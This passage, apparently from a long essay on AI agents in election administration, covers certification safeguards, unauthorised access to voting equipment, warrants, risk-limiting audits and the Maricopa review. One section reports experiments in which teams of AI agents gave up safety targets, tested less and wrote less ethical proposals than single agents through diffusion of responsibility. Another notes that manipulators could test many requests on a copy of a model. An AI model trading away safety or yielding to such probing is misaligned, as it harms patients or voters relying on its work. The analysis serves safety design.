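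A shared model is safer when a scheme needs only one office to give in. If three independent officials each have a 10 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a shared model. The shared model might therefore be safer in a statewide race so close that any county could change the winner, but it would be much more dangerous in a presidential election like that of 2020.

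These probabilities are invented, and the real officials were not fully independent, since they belonged to the same party and heard the same claims. But they did not all share one weakness that a single argument could exploit. People who wanted to manipulate a widely used model could also try a hundred versions of a request on a copy of the county's model and send the one that worked, which nobody could do with Bowers. Counties could reduce this risk by using different companies' models, though this would cause more disagreements over lawful orders.

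### Responsibility in a team of agents

A county might divide the canvass among several AI agents, with one collecting returns, another reconciling ballots and a third preparing the certificate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on other kinds of work that such a team can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, programs built by teams of one manager and eight coders had a detection rate 59 percentage points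 lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer harms and were less likely to fix those they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although the link was weaker on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any part of it.

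The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for improper requests such as helping a client get around sanctions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, though the gap was smaller for most of the other models. The experiments used only Claude models and none involved counting votes, so they are indirect evidence about a canvass. But in the invented county, the agent preparing the certificate could easily treat the precinct list as the collecting agent's responsibility. One agent should be assigned to compare the final total with every precinct on the official list, though a dishonest official would then gain the most by reconfiguring that agent.

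People also pass responsibility to others. Some of Trump's campaign lawyers doubted that alternate electors should meet in states where no lawsuit was pending. One of them, Matt Morgan, had a colleague email Chesebro that the electors were now his task. Morgan described this to the committee as "taking that responsibility to zero". The meetings went ahead, and a campaign worker who helped to organise them testified that he would not have taken part if he had known the lawyers had withdrawn. A refusal, whether by a person or an AI agent, does more good if the people still doing the work hear about it.

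### Keeping several people's signatures

A county could let an agent prepare the certificate and still require several people to sign it. Requiring more signatures can make a false certificate harder to issue, but it can also make a correct one easier to block. In the table, each member has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure, whether to sign a false certificate or to refuse to sign a correct one.

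| Who must sign | Chance that a false certificate succeeds | Chance that members block a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three members | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of four members | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| All four members | 0.01% | 34% |

In practice, members of the same party are likely to face the same pressure at the same time, so the true chances would be higher for most of these boards. On a board with two members from each party, neither party can easily certify a false result alone, but either can block a correct one. Such a board therefore needs a backup, such as Michigan's rule that the state board takes over when a county board fails to certify.

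Extra signatures add little if every member relies on the agent's total. At least one member from each party should receive the precinct returns directly and add them up without the agent. For a single race, this takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The agent could also give each signer a record of the checks it made. Raffensperger could answer Trump's claims in detail because his staff had done such checks, and a less experienced official would need the same help.

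In the invented county, a simple majority can sign the certificate, so the members who ordered the change could issue the false one themselves. If the law required three signatures from a board of two Democrats and two Republicans, those members would have to persuade at least one member of the other party, who could compare the certificate with the returns and see which precincts were missing.

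## Access to voting equipment in the name of an audit

A board member who independently adds up the precinct returns still relies on the machines that produced them, and on the office's record of who has handled those machines. In 2021, people looking for proof of fraud obtained access to voting equipment in Georgia, Colorado and Michigan with the cooperation of local election officials. An AI election agent that held an office's passwords or controlled its door badges could receive the same requests for access.

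### Coffee County, Georgia

The day after the Capitol riot, a team from SullivanStrickler, an Atlanta computer forensics firm, arrived at the election office in Coffee County. *What the Heck Happened in Coffee County, Georgia?* (Bower, 2023) reports that the team came at the request of Sidney Powell, a lawyer working with Trump's legal team. Cathy Latham, the county's Republican chair and one of Georgia's alternate electors, led them inside. Misty Hampton, who ran the office, and Eric Chaney, a member of the county election board, welcomed them. The team copied software and data from the voting system, and other activists later obtained the copies.

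Prosecutors charged Powell in 2023 with conspiring to commit computer crimes and election fraud, among other offences. Her lawyers denied that she had organised the visit. They also argued that county officials had authorised it, so nobody had used the computers "without authority", as the offence requires under Georgia's computer crime law. The second argument has some force, since a visitor would normally assume that the head of an office can let people in. But Hampton could not give permission beyond her own authority, and one member cannot act for the county board, which appears never to have voted to invite the team.

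No jury decided whether the officials' permission was valid. Powell pleaded guilty in October 2023 to six misdemeanour counts of conspiring to interfere with election duties. She received six years of probation, a $6,000 fine and an order to pay the state $2,700. Her plea did not include the computer charges, so it does little to settle the question of permission. Latham and Hampton pleaded not guilty, and their charges ended in November 2025 with the rest of the Georgia case. The state replaced the county's voting machines in 2022.

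### Mesa County, Colorado

Tina Peters, the elected clerk of Mesa County, had more authority over her county's voting equipment than anyone in the Coffee County office had over theirs. In May 2021, state staff and the vendor were due to update Mesa County's voting system. The state allowed only authorised staff who had passed background checks to attend. Peters had been in contact with activists who believed the 2020 election was stolen, and she brought in one of them under a local consultant's name. He copied the system before and after the update. The copies appeared online that August, along with some of the county's passwords.

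Peters argued that the update would erase election records, which the Civil Rights Act of 1960 requires officials to keep for 22 months after a federal election. That duty did not give her the power to choose who could copy the records. If she feared losing them, she could have asked the state or a judge to preserve them, but she instead misled other officials about who the visitor was. In August 2024 a jury convicted her on seven counts, three of them for attempting to influence a public servant through deceit, and acquitted her on three others, including identity theft. The convictions rested largely on that deceit and on her failure to follow the secretary of state's requirements.

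The secretary of state withdrew approval for the county's machines, so the county had to replace them, and a judge barred Peters from running that November's election. She was later sentenced to nine years. Trump pardoned her in December 2025, but the pardon did not cover her convictions, which were under state law. He then pressed Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who commuted her sentence. *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that she left prison on 1 June 2026 and repeated her claims about rigged machines in an interview that day. Her parole does not bar her from election work, and a California elections office has shown interest in her, according to *Nothing in Tina Peters' parole stops her from working in elections again* (Slevin, 2026). A county that gave an AI agent a list of trusted former officials would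 therefore need to keep the list current itself.

### Michigan's tabulators

Michigan has the clearest ruling on who can authorize access to voting equipment. Prosecutors say that, starting in March 2021, a private investigator working for the lawyer Stefanie Lambert collected voting equipment from clerks in Roscommon County and three townships. Bridge Michigan reports that the group allegedly took five tabulators to hotels or rented homes, where police say the group broke into the machines for "tests". Some of the equipment changed hands at a shopping mall.

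Lambert argued that the law against "undue possession" of voting equipment did not apply if a local clerk had agreed. Judge Phyllis McMillen rejected this in 2023. She ruled that outsiders need a court order or the secretary of state's permission at any time, including after the results are final (Bridge Michigan). A violation carries up to five years in prison.

The defence later found a May 2021 letter in which Jonathan Brater, the state's elections director, told a clerk that state law "entrusts clerks with choosing and maintaining their voting systems". Lambert's lawyer said that this contradicted Brater's evidence to the grand jury. But the same letter limited access to election officials, licensed vendors and accredited test laboratories. Responsibility for maintaining a machine does not include the right to lend it out, but an agent that read only the first part of the letter could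 easily conclude that it does.

Matt DePerno, a lawyer charged in the same case, has a different defence. In late 2020 he won a court order giving him access to machines in Antrim County, where officials had initially published wrong results. His lawyer argues that the Antrim litigation permitted his later actions, according to MIRS's *Judge Says AG, Staff Doesn't Have To Testify* (2025). The prosecutor replies that the charges concern machines from other counties. DePerno sought much the same access in Antrim and in the other counties, but he had a judge's permission only in Antrim.

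The prosecutions have moved slowly. Lambert, who denies wrongdoing, was due to stand trial on 2 March 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Lambert trial in Michigan tabulator case rescheduled for 2026* (2025), but her case was still pending at the end of April. As of late 2025, a judge had not yet decided whether the evidence against DePerno and Daire Rendon, a former state representative, justified a trial.

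Prosecutors did worse in a related case from Hillsdale County. Stephanie Scott, the clerk of Adams Township, refused to give up her equipment for maintenance in 2021 because she wanted to preserve old data, and police seized it that October. The state later accused her and Lambert of giving an analyst access to voters' personal information. On 30 April 2026 Judge Sara Lisznyai dismissed the felony charges. The state had treated the records as confidential because a law exempted them from public-records requests (Carmody, 2026, *Charges dismissed in Hillsdale County 2020 voting machine data breach case*), but Lisznyai disagreed (Mauger, *Judge tosses charges tied to alleged Michigan voter data breach*). Scott still faced a misdemeanour charge of disobeying the secretary of state. An agent that refused to share such records could not safely have called the request a felony, but it could have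 cited the state's instructions.

Another Michigan clerk, Michelle McQueer of Bridgewater Township, had a similar worry and sued in August 2026 over a state rule on deleting electronic pollbook data, the digital record of who has checked in to vote. The Michigan Court of Claims issued its *Order Granting Expedited Consideration, Setting Initial Schedule, and Temporarily Preserving Evidence* (2026) a day after she filed. *Judge orders Michigan election chief to preserve pollbook data after voting* (Cohen, 2026) reports that in October a judge ordered the state to preserve the data after the midterm vote. Cohen expected the ruling to feed false claims about the election, and it may have. Even so, McQueer got a preservation order without locking up any machines or inviting in an outsider.

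### The Fulton County seizure and other federal demands

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents took about 700 boxes of 2020 ballots and other records from Fulton County, Georgia. Unlike the visitors to Coffee County, they had a search warrant signed by a federal magistrate judge. The warrant was based on two possible crimes: failing to keep election records for the required 22 months, and depriving voters of a fair election through false registrations or ballots. The agent who applied for it listed problems such as missing ballot images and ballots scanned more than once, and wrote that these would be crimes if they were intentional.

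The county asked a federal judge to order the records returned. It argued that the FBI had described old mistakes without evidence of intent, and that the time limit for prosecuting had passed. These objections are substantial, especially the first, because the affidavit relies heavily on conditional claims. But the county could raise them only after the records were taken, because a warrant lets officers seize property before the owner can contest it.

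By November the dispute also involved copies of the seized records. A judge ordered the county to give Georgia's State Election Board a digital copy, according to Associated Press' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). The copy had to be unredacted and was due on Wednesday, 25 November (WSB-TV's *Fulton County ordered to give state board unredacted 2020 election records* (2026)). A judge stopped the handover hours before it was due to happen, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026).

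Other federal demands have had less legal force. The Justice Department has asked many states for voter records that include birth dates and driver's licence numbers, and has sued some that refused. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in Michigan's favour that the 1960 Act does not authorise such demands (Michigan Public, 2026). Peters had relied on the same Act, and the Fulton warrant cited it. A federal judge dismissed the department's suit against Maryland in the same week as the Michigan ruling (Smyth, 2026). Shortly before the midterms, Peters and Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer on Trump's call to Raffensperger, were among those urging the commerce secretary to seize voting machines (Democracy Docket, *Cleta Mitchell and Tina Peters want Trump’s commerce secretary to seize voting*). No news report appears to describe such a seizure.

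An election agent would have to distinguish letters, subpoenas and warrants, which may all carry a federal letterhead. A letter demanding records has no legal force of its own if the statute it relies on does not apply, and the county can refuse and wait to be sued. A subpoena compels the county to produce something but usually leaves time to ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, whereas a warrant takes effect when officers arrive. The Arizona Senate used subpoenas to obtain Maricopa County's ballots in 2021.

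### Four questions for an agent that holds the keys

In Coffee County, Mesa County and Michigan, an official who normally controlled the equipment approved the access. An agent that only followed the responsible official's instructions would have issued the passwords each time. A county's list of who may instruct the agent therefore has to specify who can authorize each kind of act, because a person who can order a routine test may have no power to admit an outsider.

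Suppose the clerk in the invented county tells the AI agent to give a badge and a login for the weekend to a consultant who works for the losing candidate. In a letter, a lawyer calls the visit an audit and says the clerk has a duty to preserve records. On another day, FBI agents arrive with a warrant for the same ballots and data. The AI agent could ask the same questions about both visits.

| Question | The clerk's consultant | The FBI's warrant |
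|---|---|---|
| Does this person have power over this equipment? | The clerk runs the office, but under a rule like Michigan's cannot admit outsiders alone | Yes, for the items and places the warrant lists |
| Is there a court order? | No, only a lawyer's letter | Yes; the county's lawyer can confirm it with the court |
| Who must be present? | State rules may require authorised staff or observers, and the clerk has named none | Federal rules require an inventory, made in front of a second officer and someone from the office if possible |
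| Can the act be undone? | No; nobody can recall a copy, and the county may have to replace the machines | Partly; a court can order the ballots returned, but cannot restore unbroken county custody |

The agent should decline the clerk's request, leave the existing passwords in place, record the request, and notify the county's lawyer and the state's chief election official. It should also tell the clerk how to seek access lawfully, by asking the secretary of state or a judge. If the clerk fears that an update will destroy records, the agent can ask the state to postpone it while someone checks, since the concern may be valid even if the clerk's proposed remedy is wrong. The agent doesn't need to decide whether the clerk is committing a crime, a question that Michigan judges have found difficult.

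If the state's own officials were hiding a fault in the machines, this refusal would help them hide it, because it sends every outsider to those officials. The main protection against this is going to court, which worked for DePerno in Antrim and for McQueer.

The agent has no comparable ground to refuse the warrant. It may think, perhaps rightly, that the evidence is thin, but a judge has already approved the search, and the county can challenge that decision afterwards. If the agent hid files, changed passwords or delayed the officers with invented errors, it could expose county staff to obstruction charges. It can still check that the officers are searching the address and taking the items listed in the warrant. A warrant to take 2020 ballots does not cover this year's returns or allow anyone to change a total.

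The agent would be most useful for keeping records. It could log each box and file with the time and the name of the officer who took it, and compare that log with the FBI's inventory. It should alert the county's lawyer at once and let the lawyer decide whom else to tell, since a court may have ordered secrecy. If the seizure came during a canvass, the agent should ask, through the lawyer, to keep copies of the returns, because the county might miss its certification deadline without them. In a later recount, the log would help a judge decide whether the ballots the FBI gave back were the same ones it had taken.

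When an order sets a deadline for an act that cannot be undone, the agent should prepare early, carry out the act only when it is due, and have the lawyer check just beforehand that the order is still in force. If an agent in Fulton County had sent the unredacted copies to the State Election Board as soon as the order arrived, the later intervention would have come too late.

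## Risk-limiting audits compared with the 2021 Maricopa County review

Anyone can call an examination of ballots an audit, as the lawyer's letter did for the clerk's weekend visitor. An election agent might receive findings from such an examination along with a demand to change or withhold a result, and it would need to judge how reliable they are. A useful standard is the risk-limiting audit (RLA), a check of randomly drawn paper ballots that caps the chance of leaving a wrong reported outcome uncorrected. The Arizona Senate ordered a review of Maricopa County's 2020 ballots that fell far short of that standard, even though it agreed with the official result.

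### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong reported outcome. The outcome is who won, so small errors in the totals matter only if they change the winner. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) uses essentially this definition and caps the limit at 5 percent for statewide contests in most counties.

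If the scanner count gives the wrong winner, an audit with a 5 percent risk limit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which replaces the reported outcome. If the scanner count gives the right winner, the audit can at worst waste time. The limit applies only when the reported winner is wrong, so it does not mean that one in 20 audited winners actually lost.

*PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes an audit method, used in Rhode Island, in which auditors can either conclude that the reported outcome is correct or draw more ballots. They never reverse the outcome based on a sample alone. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) notes that a procedure that always required a full hand count would satisfy any risk limit. Sampling can avoid most of that work when the reported outcome is correct.

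### Auditing a 55–45 result

In a ballot-polling audit, people draw ballots at random and read them, without using the machine's record of each ballot. The most popular version is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Stark, a statistician, also helped write the formulas that Colorado uses.

Suppose officials report that a candidate won 55–45, and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors keep a running score that starts at 1, as *RAIRE* (2019) sets out, and proceed as follows:

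1. Draw a ballot at random.
2. Multiply the score by 1.10 if the ballot is for the reported winner, or by 0.90 if it is for the loser.
3. Stop and accept the outcome if the score has reached 20. Otherwise, draw another ballot or count everything by hand.

The multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. A random ballot has a 55 percent chance of being for the winner if the report is right and a 50 percent chance if the race was tied, so the multiplier for a winner's ballot is 0.55/0.50, or 1.10. For a loser's ballot, it is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. The score measures how much better the reported result fits the sample than a tie does.

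The audit stops when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. In a tied race the score would not grow on average, because 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported loser really won, the chance is smaller still. This holds even if the auditors check the score after every ballot. According to *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), that is the advantage of the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 and that BRAVO adapts.

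If the reported result is right, the auditors should expect to draw roughly 600 ballots. Each ballot would add an average of 0.55 × ln 1.10 + 0.45 × ln 0.90, or about 0.0050, to the logarithm of the score, which needs to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. A sample with 330 ballots for the winner and 270 for the loser would give a score of 20.2. If only 312 of the 600 were for the winner, the score would be about 0.5 and the auditors would have to continue.

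A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, but the equipment has to keep a record that staff can match to each ballot. In Boulder County, Colorado, scanning prints a number on every ballot and stores the same number with its votes (Boulder County, 2026). Auditors can then pull a particular ballot and check whether the machine read it correctly.

If a 55–45 result is wrong, the records must overstate the winner's lead by at least 10 votes per 100 ballots. One wrong record can overstate it by at most two votes, so at least 5 percent of the records must be wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* ballots includes none of them is about 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at 59 ballots. The formulas used in practice require slightly larger samples, so that one stray error does not force a full count. Stark and others have since published a paper on "mismatch-based" audits, *Doing More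 with Less*, which *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) cites.

Narrow margins increase both numbers, but they increase the one for ballot polling much more. These figures assume a 5 percent risk limit, a vote for one of two candidates on every ballot, and no errors in the comparison sample.

| Reported result | Ballots expected with polling | Ballots needed with comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | About 150 | 29 |
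| 55–45 | About 600 | 59 |
| 51–49 | About 15,000 | 299 |
| 50.75–49.25 (the invented county) | About 27,000 | 398 |

Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample needed for a ballot-comparison audit and quadruples the sample needed for a ballot-polling audit. In the invented county, ballot polling would require staff to read nearly half of the 60,000 ballots, so they could reasonably count them all instead.

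Other voting systems, such as the single transferable vote, can be harder to audit. Voters rank candidates and officials eliminate the weakest in rounds, so a tiny margin in an early round can complicate an audit. An audit can sometimes ignore such margins and check only who won. Heitzmann's *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) describes an election in which a close call between two candidates did not matter, because whichever survived was certain to be eliminated soon afterwards.

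### What the method needs and what it leaves out

An RLA checks the machine count against the paper ballots, so if somebody removes or replaces ballots before the audit, the auditors may confirm a false result. Colorado requires each county to keep ballots in sealed containers and to maintain a list of every batch independently of the voting system. The audit board, whose members the major parties nominate, checks the seals against the chain-of-custody logs.

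Nobody should be able to predict which ballots the auditors will draw. Colorado counties upload their machine records on the tenth day after the election, along with a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die 20 times to produce the random seed, a number that software uses to select the ballots. A dishonest official therefore can't correct only the records that the auditors are about to check. Georgia also used dice in November 2026, when randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 of them to begin a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

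Even a well-run RLA does not establish that the people who voted were eligible or that staff checked their signatures properly. It could not have settled Jefferson Griffin's challenge in North Carolina, which concerned voters' registration records and ID. It also would not have exposed the forged witness signatures in Bladen County, because a scanner can correctly read a fraudulently obtained ballot. The risk limit applies only to the contests that officials select for audit.

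### The complaint about wide margins in Colorado

The Boulder County Republicans who objected to certifying the 2026 midterm complained that the audit covered only "races won by wide margins", as Robinson reported.

Colorado's secretary of state, not the county, chooses which contests to audit. By the Friday after a general election, the secretary must select at least one statewide contest and at least one other in each county. The rule lists seven factors to consider, starting with how close the contests are and including the number of ballots, any concern about accuracy, and whether clerks can finish before the canvass deadline. In 2024 the state selected every statewide race, according to the Colorado Secretary of State (2024).

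Boulder's audit of the June 2026 primary included close races. John Hickenlooper led Julie Gonzales by 2,136 votes in the county in the Democratic primary for US Senate, and the margins in the other two audited contests were 4,554 and 2,721 votes. The three margins ranged from 2.1 to 4.5 percent of the county's 100,423 ballot cards. The audit board examined 289 cards in one day under a 3 percent risk limit and found no discrepancies.

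News reports about the refusals don't name the contests audited in November 2026, though the rule requires the state to publish a list. The complaint may well be accurate, because few partisan contests in Boulder were likely to be close. Phil Weiser won the governor's race with 61 percent of the statewide vote, and voters in Boulder's primary had returned six times as many Democratic ballots as Republican ones. In a similar case that month, Texas's first mandatory statewide RLA included a Senate race that James Talarico had won by 12 points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

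Auditing a race with a wide margin takes fewer ballots, but the risk limit is the same, so the test is just as strong. Colorado's legislature gave the smaller sample as a reason for adopting the method, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*. Colorado's comparison audits record the votes in every contest on each sampled ballot, so the sample also provides some evidence about other races. But it does not give those races a risk limit, and a sample large enough for a landslide could easily miss the few errors that would change the result of a close local race.

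The Republicans' complaint therefore identifies a real gap. Jena Griswold, the official who chose which contests to audit in 2026, was also running for attorney general, and her own race was among those audited in Boulder's primary. There is no sign that this affected her choice, but a state could avoid the question by automatically auditing the closest contest in each county. Under the current rule, the public can recommend contests before the Friday deadline, so a party can ask for a close race to be audited.

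David Brown objected that the county's canvassers could not examine the election software. A risk-limiting audit largely resolves this objection for the contests it covers, because comparing paper and machine records can reveal a wrong outcome whatever caused it. The audit does not address his concerns about signatures. On chain of custody, at least two canvass board members must watch the first round of the audit, and members may serve on the audit board that checks the seals.

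Colorado's statewide audit found no discrepancies caused by voting-system errors, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

### The Arizona Senate's review

Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes in 2020, and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, cast about 2.1 million of the state's ballots. The county's Republican-dominated board of supervisors hired two accredited laboratories to examine its voting equipment. The laboratories found that the machines had not been hacked and had counted accurately, according to Zero Day's *Controversial Maricopa "Audit" Concludes that Biden Won by More Votes*. The county also recounted a sample of ballots by hand.

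Republican state senators asked for another audit, and the county refused. Senate President Karen Fann and Senator Warren Petersen obtained the ballots by subpoena, and the Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a cybersecurity firm that had never audited an election, Courthouse News Service reported. Trump's allies funded the firm and gave it direction, according to ProPublica.

The senators' request had some justification. The county had chosen the laboratories that cleared its equipment, many Trump voters distrusted the result, and legislators who write election laws have a reason to examine how those laws work. A full hand count could also have been a stronger check than a sample. But the reasons for wanting an independent review are also reasons to bar candidates' allies from paying for it.

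Law&Crime reported that, besides counting ballots, the firm's workers looked for watermarks under ultraviolet light, measured the ballots' thickness and inspected them for bamboo fibres. An RLA has a rule for when auditors have enough evidence, but it is hard to say what finding would have ended the search for suspicious paper, or how many odd-looking ballots would have been normal.

In September 2021 the firm reported these totals for the presidential race in Maricopa County:

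| Candidate | Official count | Cyber Ninjas' count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 1,040,774 | 1,040,873 | +99 |
| Trump | 995,665 | 995,404 | −261 |

Biden's lead in the county grew by 360 votes. Doug Logan, the firm's chief executive, told senators that the ballots "very accurately correlate with the official canvass numbers", Bradner and Rappard reported for CNN.

Logan and his contractors then listed other suspected irregularities, while conceding several times that there could be innocent explanations. They argued that a matching tally did not address other problems with how the county had run the election, according to the Arizona Daily Star. This is true in general, including for RLAs, but a suspected irregularity is only a reason to check the records behind it. The county checked them and published a 93-page reply, which concluded that the review had correctly identified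 one error, the double counting of 50 ballots, according to KRDO. Fifty ballots could not have changed the result, though the reply also needed checking because it came from the office under criticism.

### Why the matching totals prove little

The hand count is not strong evidence for Biden's win, even though his opponents paid for it. Maricopa County announced that the draft report confirmed its canvass. Good Morning America's *GOP-led review of Arizona ballots reaffirms Biden's win* reports that Fann agreed the totals were close and found it ironic that Arizona's secretary of state and others had called the review a sham. She had a point, because people who thought the procedure worthless before the result should not have relied on it afterwards.

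Three outside election experts later examined the firm's records and concluded that it had counted neither the ballots nor the votes accurately. In a report quoted by Election Law Blog, they wrote that the review had cost about $9 million over seven months and "proven absolutely nothing". Analysts who went through tens of thousands of newly released records said that nobody could validate or replicate the hand count, and they considered its reported results invented. Logan had called the firm's ballot counts "screwy" in text messages that journalists obtained.

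It is also a little surprising that the review's total for each candidate was within 0.03 percent of the official one, because hand counters in Goggin and colleagues' experiment missed a candidate's total by an average of 1.4 percent. This is a reason to ask for the underlying tally sheets before believing the figures, but it does not show that anyone made them up, since errors partly cancel in a count of two million ballots. The county's own hand-counted sample and the laboratories' examination are better evidence for the official result.

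A comparison audit could have tested the outcome with much less work. The statewide margin was 10,457 votes out of about 3.3 million ballots. At a 5 percent risk limit, auditors would have needed to check roughly 1,900 ballots if Arizona's equipment had kept records that staff could match to individual ballots. A ballot-polling audit would have required about 600,000.

### Later official use of the records

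Cyber Ninjas closed in 2022, but officials continued to use its work. Mark Brnovich, Arizona's Republican attorney general, reviewed the material that year. In early 2026 a federal grand jury subpoenaed the Senate's digital data from the review. Petersen, by then the Senate president, said, "The FBI has the records" (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

Kris Mayes, the Democratic attorney general, said the subpoena was "not a legitimate law enforcement inquiry", as reported in Axios' *Feds subpoena Arizona Senate for debunked 2020 audit records* (2026). Petersen was campaigning for her job at the time, so both had a political interest in the dispute.

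The data may include scans and photographs of ballots. Maricopa County destroyed the original ballots after two years, as state law requires, so investigators can no longer compare the images with them. An AI agent asked to find fraudulent votes in those images could report what they appear to show, but it could not establish that the set was complete or that nobody had altered the images while the firm or the Senate held them.

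### What an agent should check in an audit

An election agent can check five properties of an audit without taking a view on who should have won.

| Property | Colorado's audits | The Maricopa review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | The state publishes the risk limit at least 32 days before the election | The firm used untested methods to examine the paper |
| A stopping condition | The auditors meet the risk limit or count every ballot | The hand count had a natural end, but the search for irregularities had none |
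| Random selection, or a full count | Public dice rolls determine the sample | A full count |
| Observers from both sides | Party nominees examine the ballots, and canvassers watch | One party's senators ordered it, and one candidate's allies funded it |
| Reproducible data | The seed is public and the paper remains available for checking | Outside analysts could not reproduce the count |

Setting the rules in advance can matter even when auditors are honest. *PROVIDENCE* notes that MINERVA, another ballot-polling method, has a proven risk limit if officials set the schedule of rounds before they draw any ballots. If they change the schedule after seeing the first sample, the proof no longer applies.

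Reproducibility is the easiest property for software to test. An agent could recompute the hash of each machine record, enter the published seed into the state's random-number program, and confirm that the program selects the same ballots. Where each ballot is a single card, the agent could also compare the number of cards in the batch list with the number of ballots the county accepted. Boulder County reported 100,423 of each in its primary. Fewer cards than ballots would suggest that somebody had left ballots out before the draw. Colorado removes the votes from the public version of any record that could identify a particular voter, so only officials and party observers can do some of the checks.

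The agent should give an audit less weight if it lacks one of these properties, but the lack does not prove the findings wrong. A badly designed review might still find a box of uncounted ballots. The agent should then send that claim to someone who can check the box, and ignore the review's totals.

A sound audit does not give the agent authority to change a result either, and the agent still has to check what the law requires next. In Colorado, the secretary of state can order a full hand count or tell a county to delay its canvass, and a county's board cannot certify without the state's authorisation. An agent there should hold the certificate while a required audit continues. The Arizona Senate's contractors had no comparable power over Maricopa County's certificate.

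In the invented county, a comparison audit of the disputed race would require examining about 398 ballots. Boulder examined 289 in a day, so the county could probably finish within its three days, provided its scanners number the ballots. If the board's majority instead asked the agent to hold the certificate until a private firm examined the paper for fibres, the agent should record the request, send it to the county's lawyer and continue with the canvass.

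## Disputed technical audits in Bolivia in 2019 and Brazil in 2022

The Arizona Senate's contractors agreed with the official count in the end, but analysts in Bolivia and Brazil argued from patterns in election data that a result should not stand. An election agent could receive a similar analysis from a board, a party or a respected international observer. It would have to check whether the pattern is real and whether an honest count would also have produced it.

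### Late votes from areas that favour one candidate

Suppose the invented county is a town and the hills around it, and the hill precincts report last because staff have to drive the memory cards down.

| Area | Winner | Loser | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, reported by 9 p.m. | 18,400 | 21,600 | 46% |
| Hills, reported by midnight | 12,050 | 7,950 | 60% |
| County | 30,450 | 29,550 | 51% |

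At 9 p.m., with two-thirds of the ballots counted, the eventual winner trails by 3,200 votes. An analyst working for the loser calculates that a random sample of 20,000 voters from an electorate like the town's would essentially never give the winner 60 percent. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to the hill voters because they are not a random sample of the town.

An anomaly is evidence of fraud only if it is more likely in a dishonest count than in an honest one. Suppose the agent initially estimates a 1 percent chance that somebody altered the returns from the hills. A late surge would appear in 95 percent of altered counts, but also in 90 percent of honest ones, because people in the hills usually vote this way. The surge multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the chance stays at about 1 percent.

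One hill precinct's reported total might differ from the copy that poll workers taped to the door. If such a mismatch occurs in half of altered counts and in one honest count in 500, finding one multiplies the odds that the count was altered by 250 and raises the chance to about 72 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a single mismatched sheet can matter more than a dramatic graph.

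### Bolivia's two counts

Evo Morales ran for a fourth term as Bolivia's president on 20 October 2019. Voters had refused in 2016 to lift the term limits, and a court had let him run anyway. To win without a runoff, he needed a majority, or 40 percent of the vote and a lead of 10 points, according to CEPR's *Nickels Before Dimes*. (CEPR, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, is a Washington think tank that has criticised the case against Morales from the start.)

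Bolivia held a preliminary count and an official count, both based on the same tally sheets. Poll workers at each of 34,555 voting tables counted paper ballots by hand and filled in a tally sheet. For the preliminary count, an operator used a phone app to send a photograph of the sheet and its typed totals to a central office. Staff there retyped the totals from the photograph and added the sheet to the count if the two sets of figures matched. The official count, the only legally binding one, used the paper sheets and took five days.

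On election night the authorities stopped publishing preliminary results with about 84 percent counted and Morales 7.87 points ahead of Carlos Mesa. Nearly 24 hours later they announced a lead of 10.15 points. The official result was 47.08 percent to 36.51, a lead of 10.57 points, which cleared the threshold by about 35,000 votes out of 6.1 million.

Accounts of the halt contradict each other. *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Escobari and Hoover, 2020) reports that the head of the electoral court said she wanted to avoid confusion with the official count. The firm running the system later said the court had ordered the halt for no technical reason, according to the same paper. Bolivian prosecutors, assisted by international experts, eventually blamed a series of technical errors, according to *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez,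 2024).

### The statistical claim by the Organization of American States

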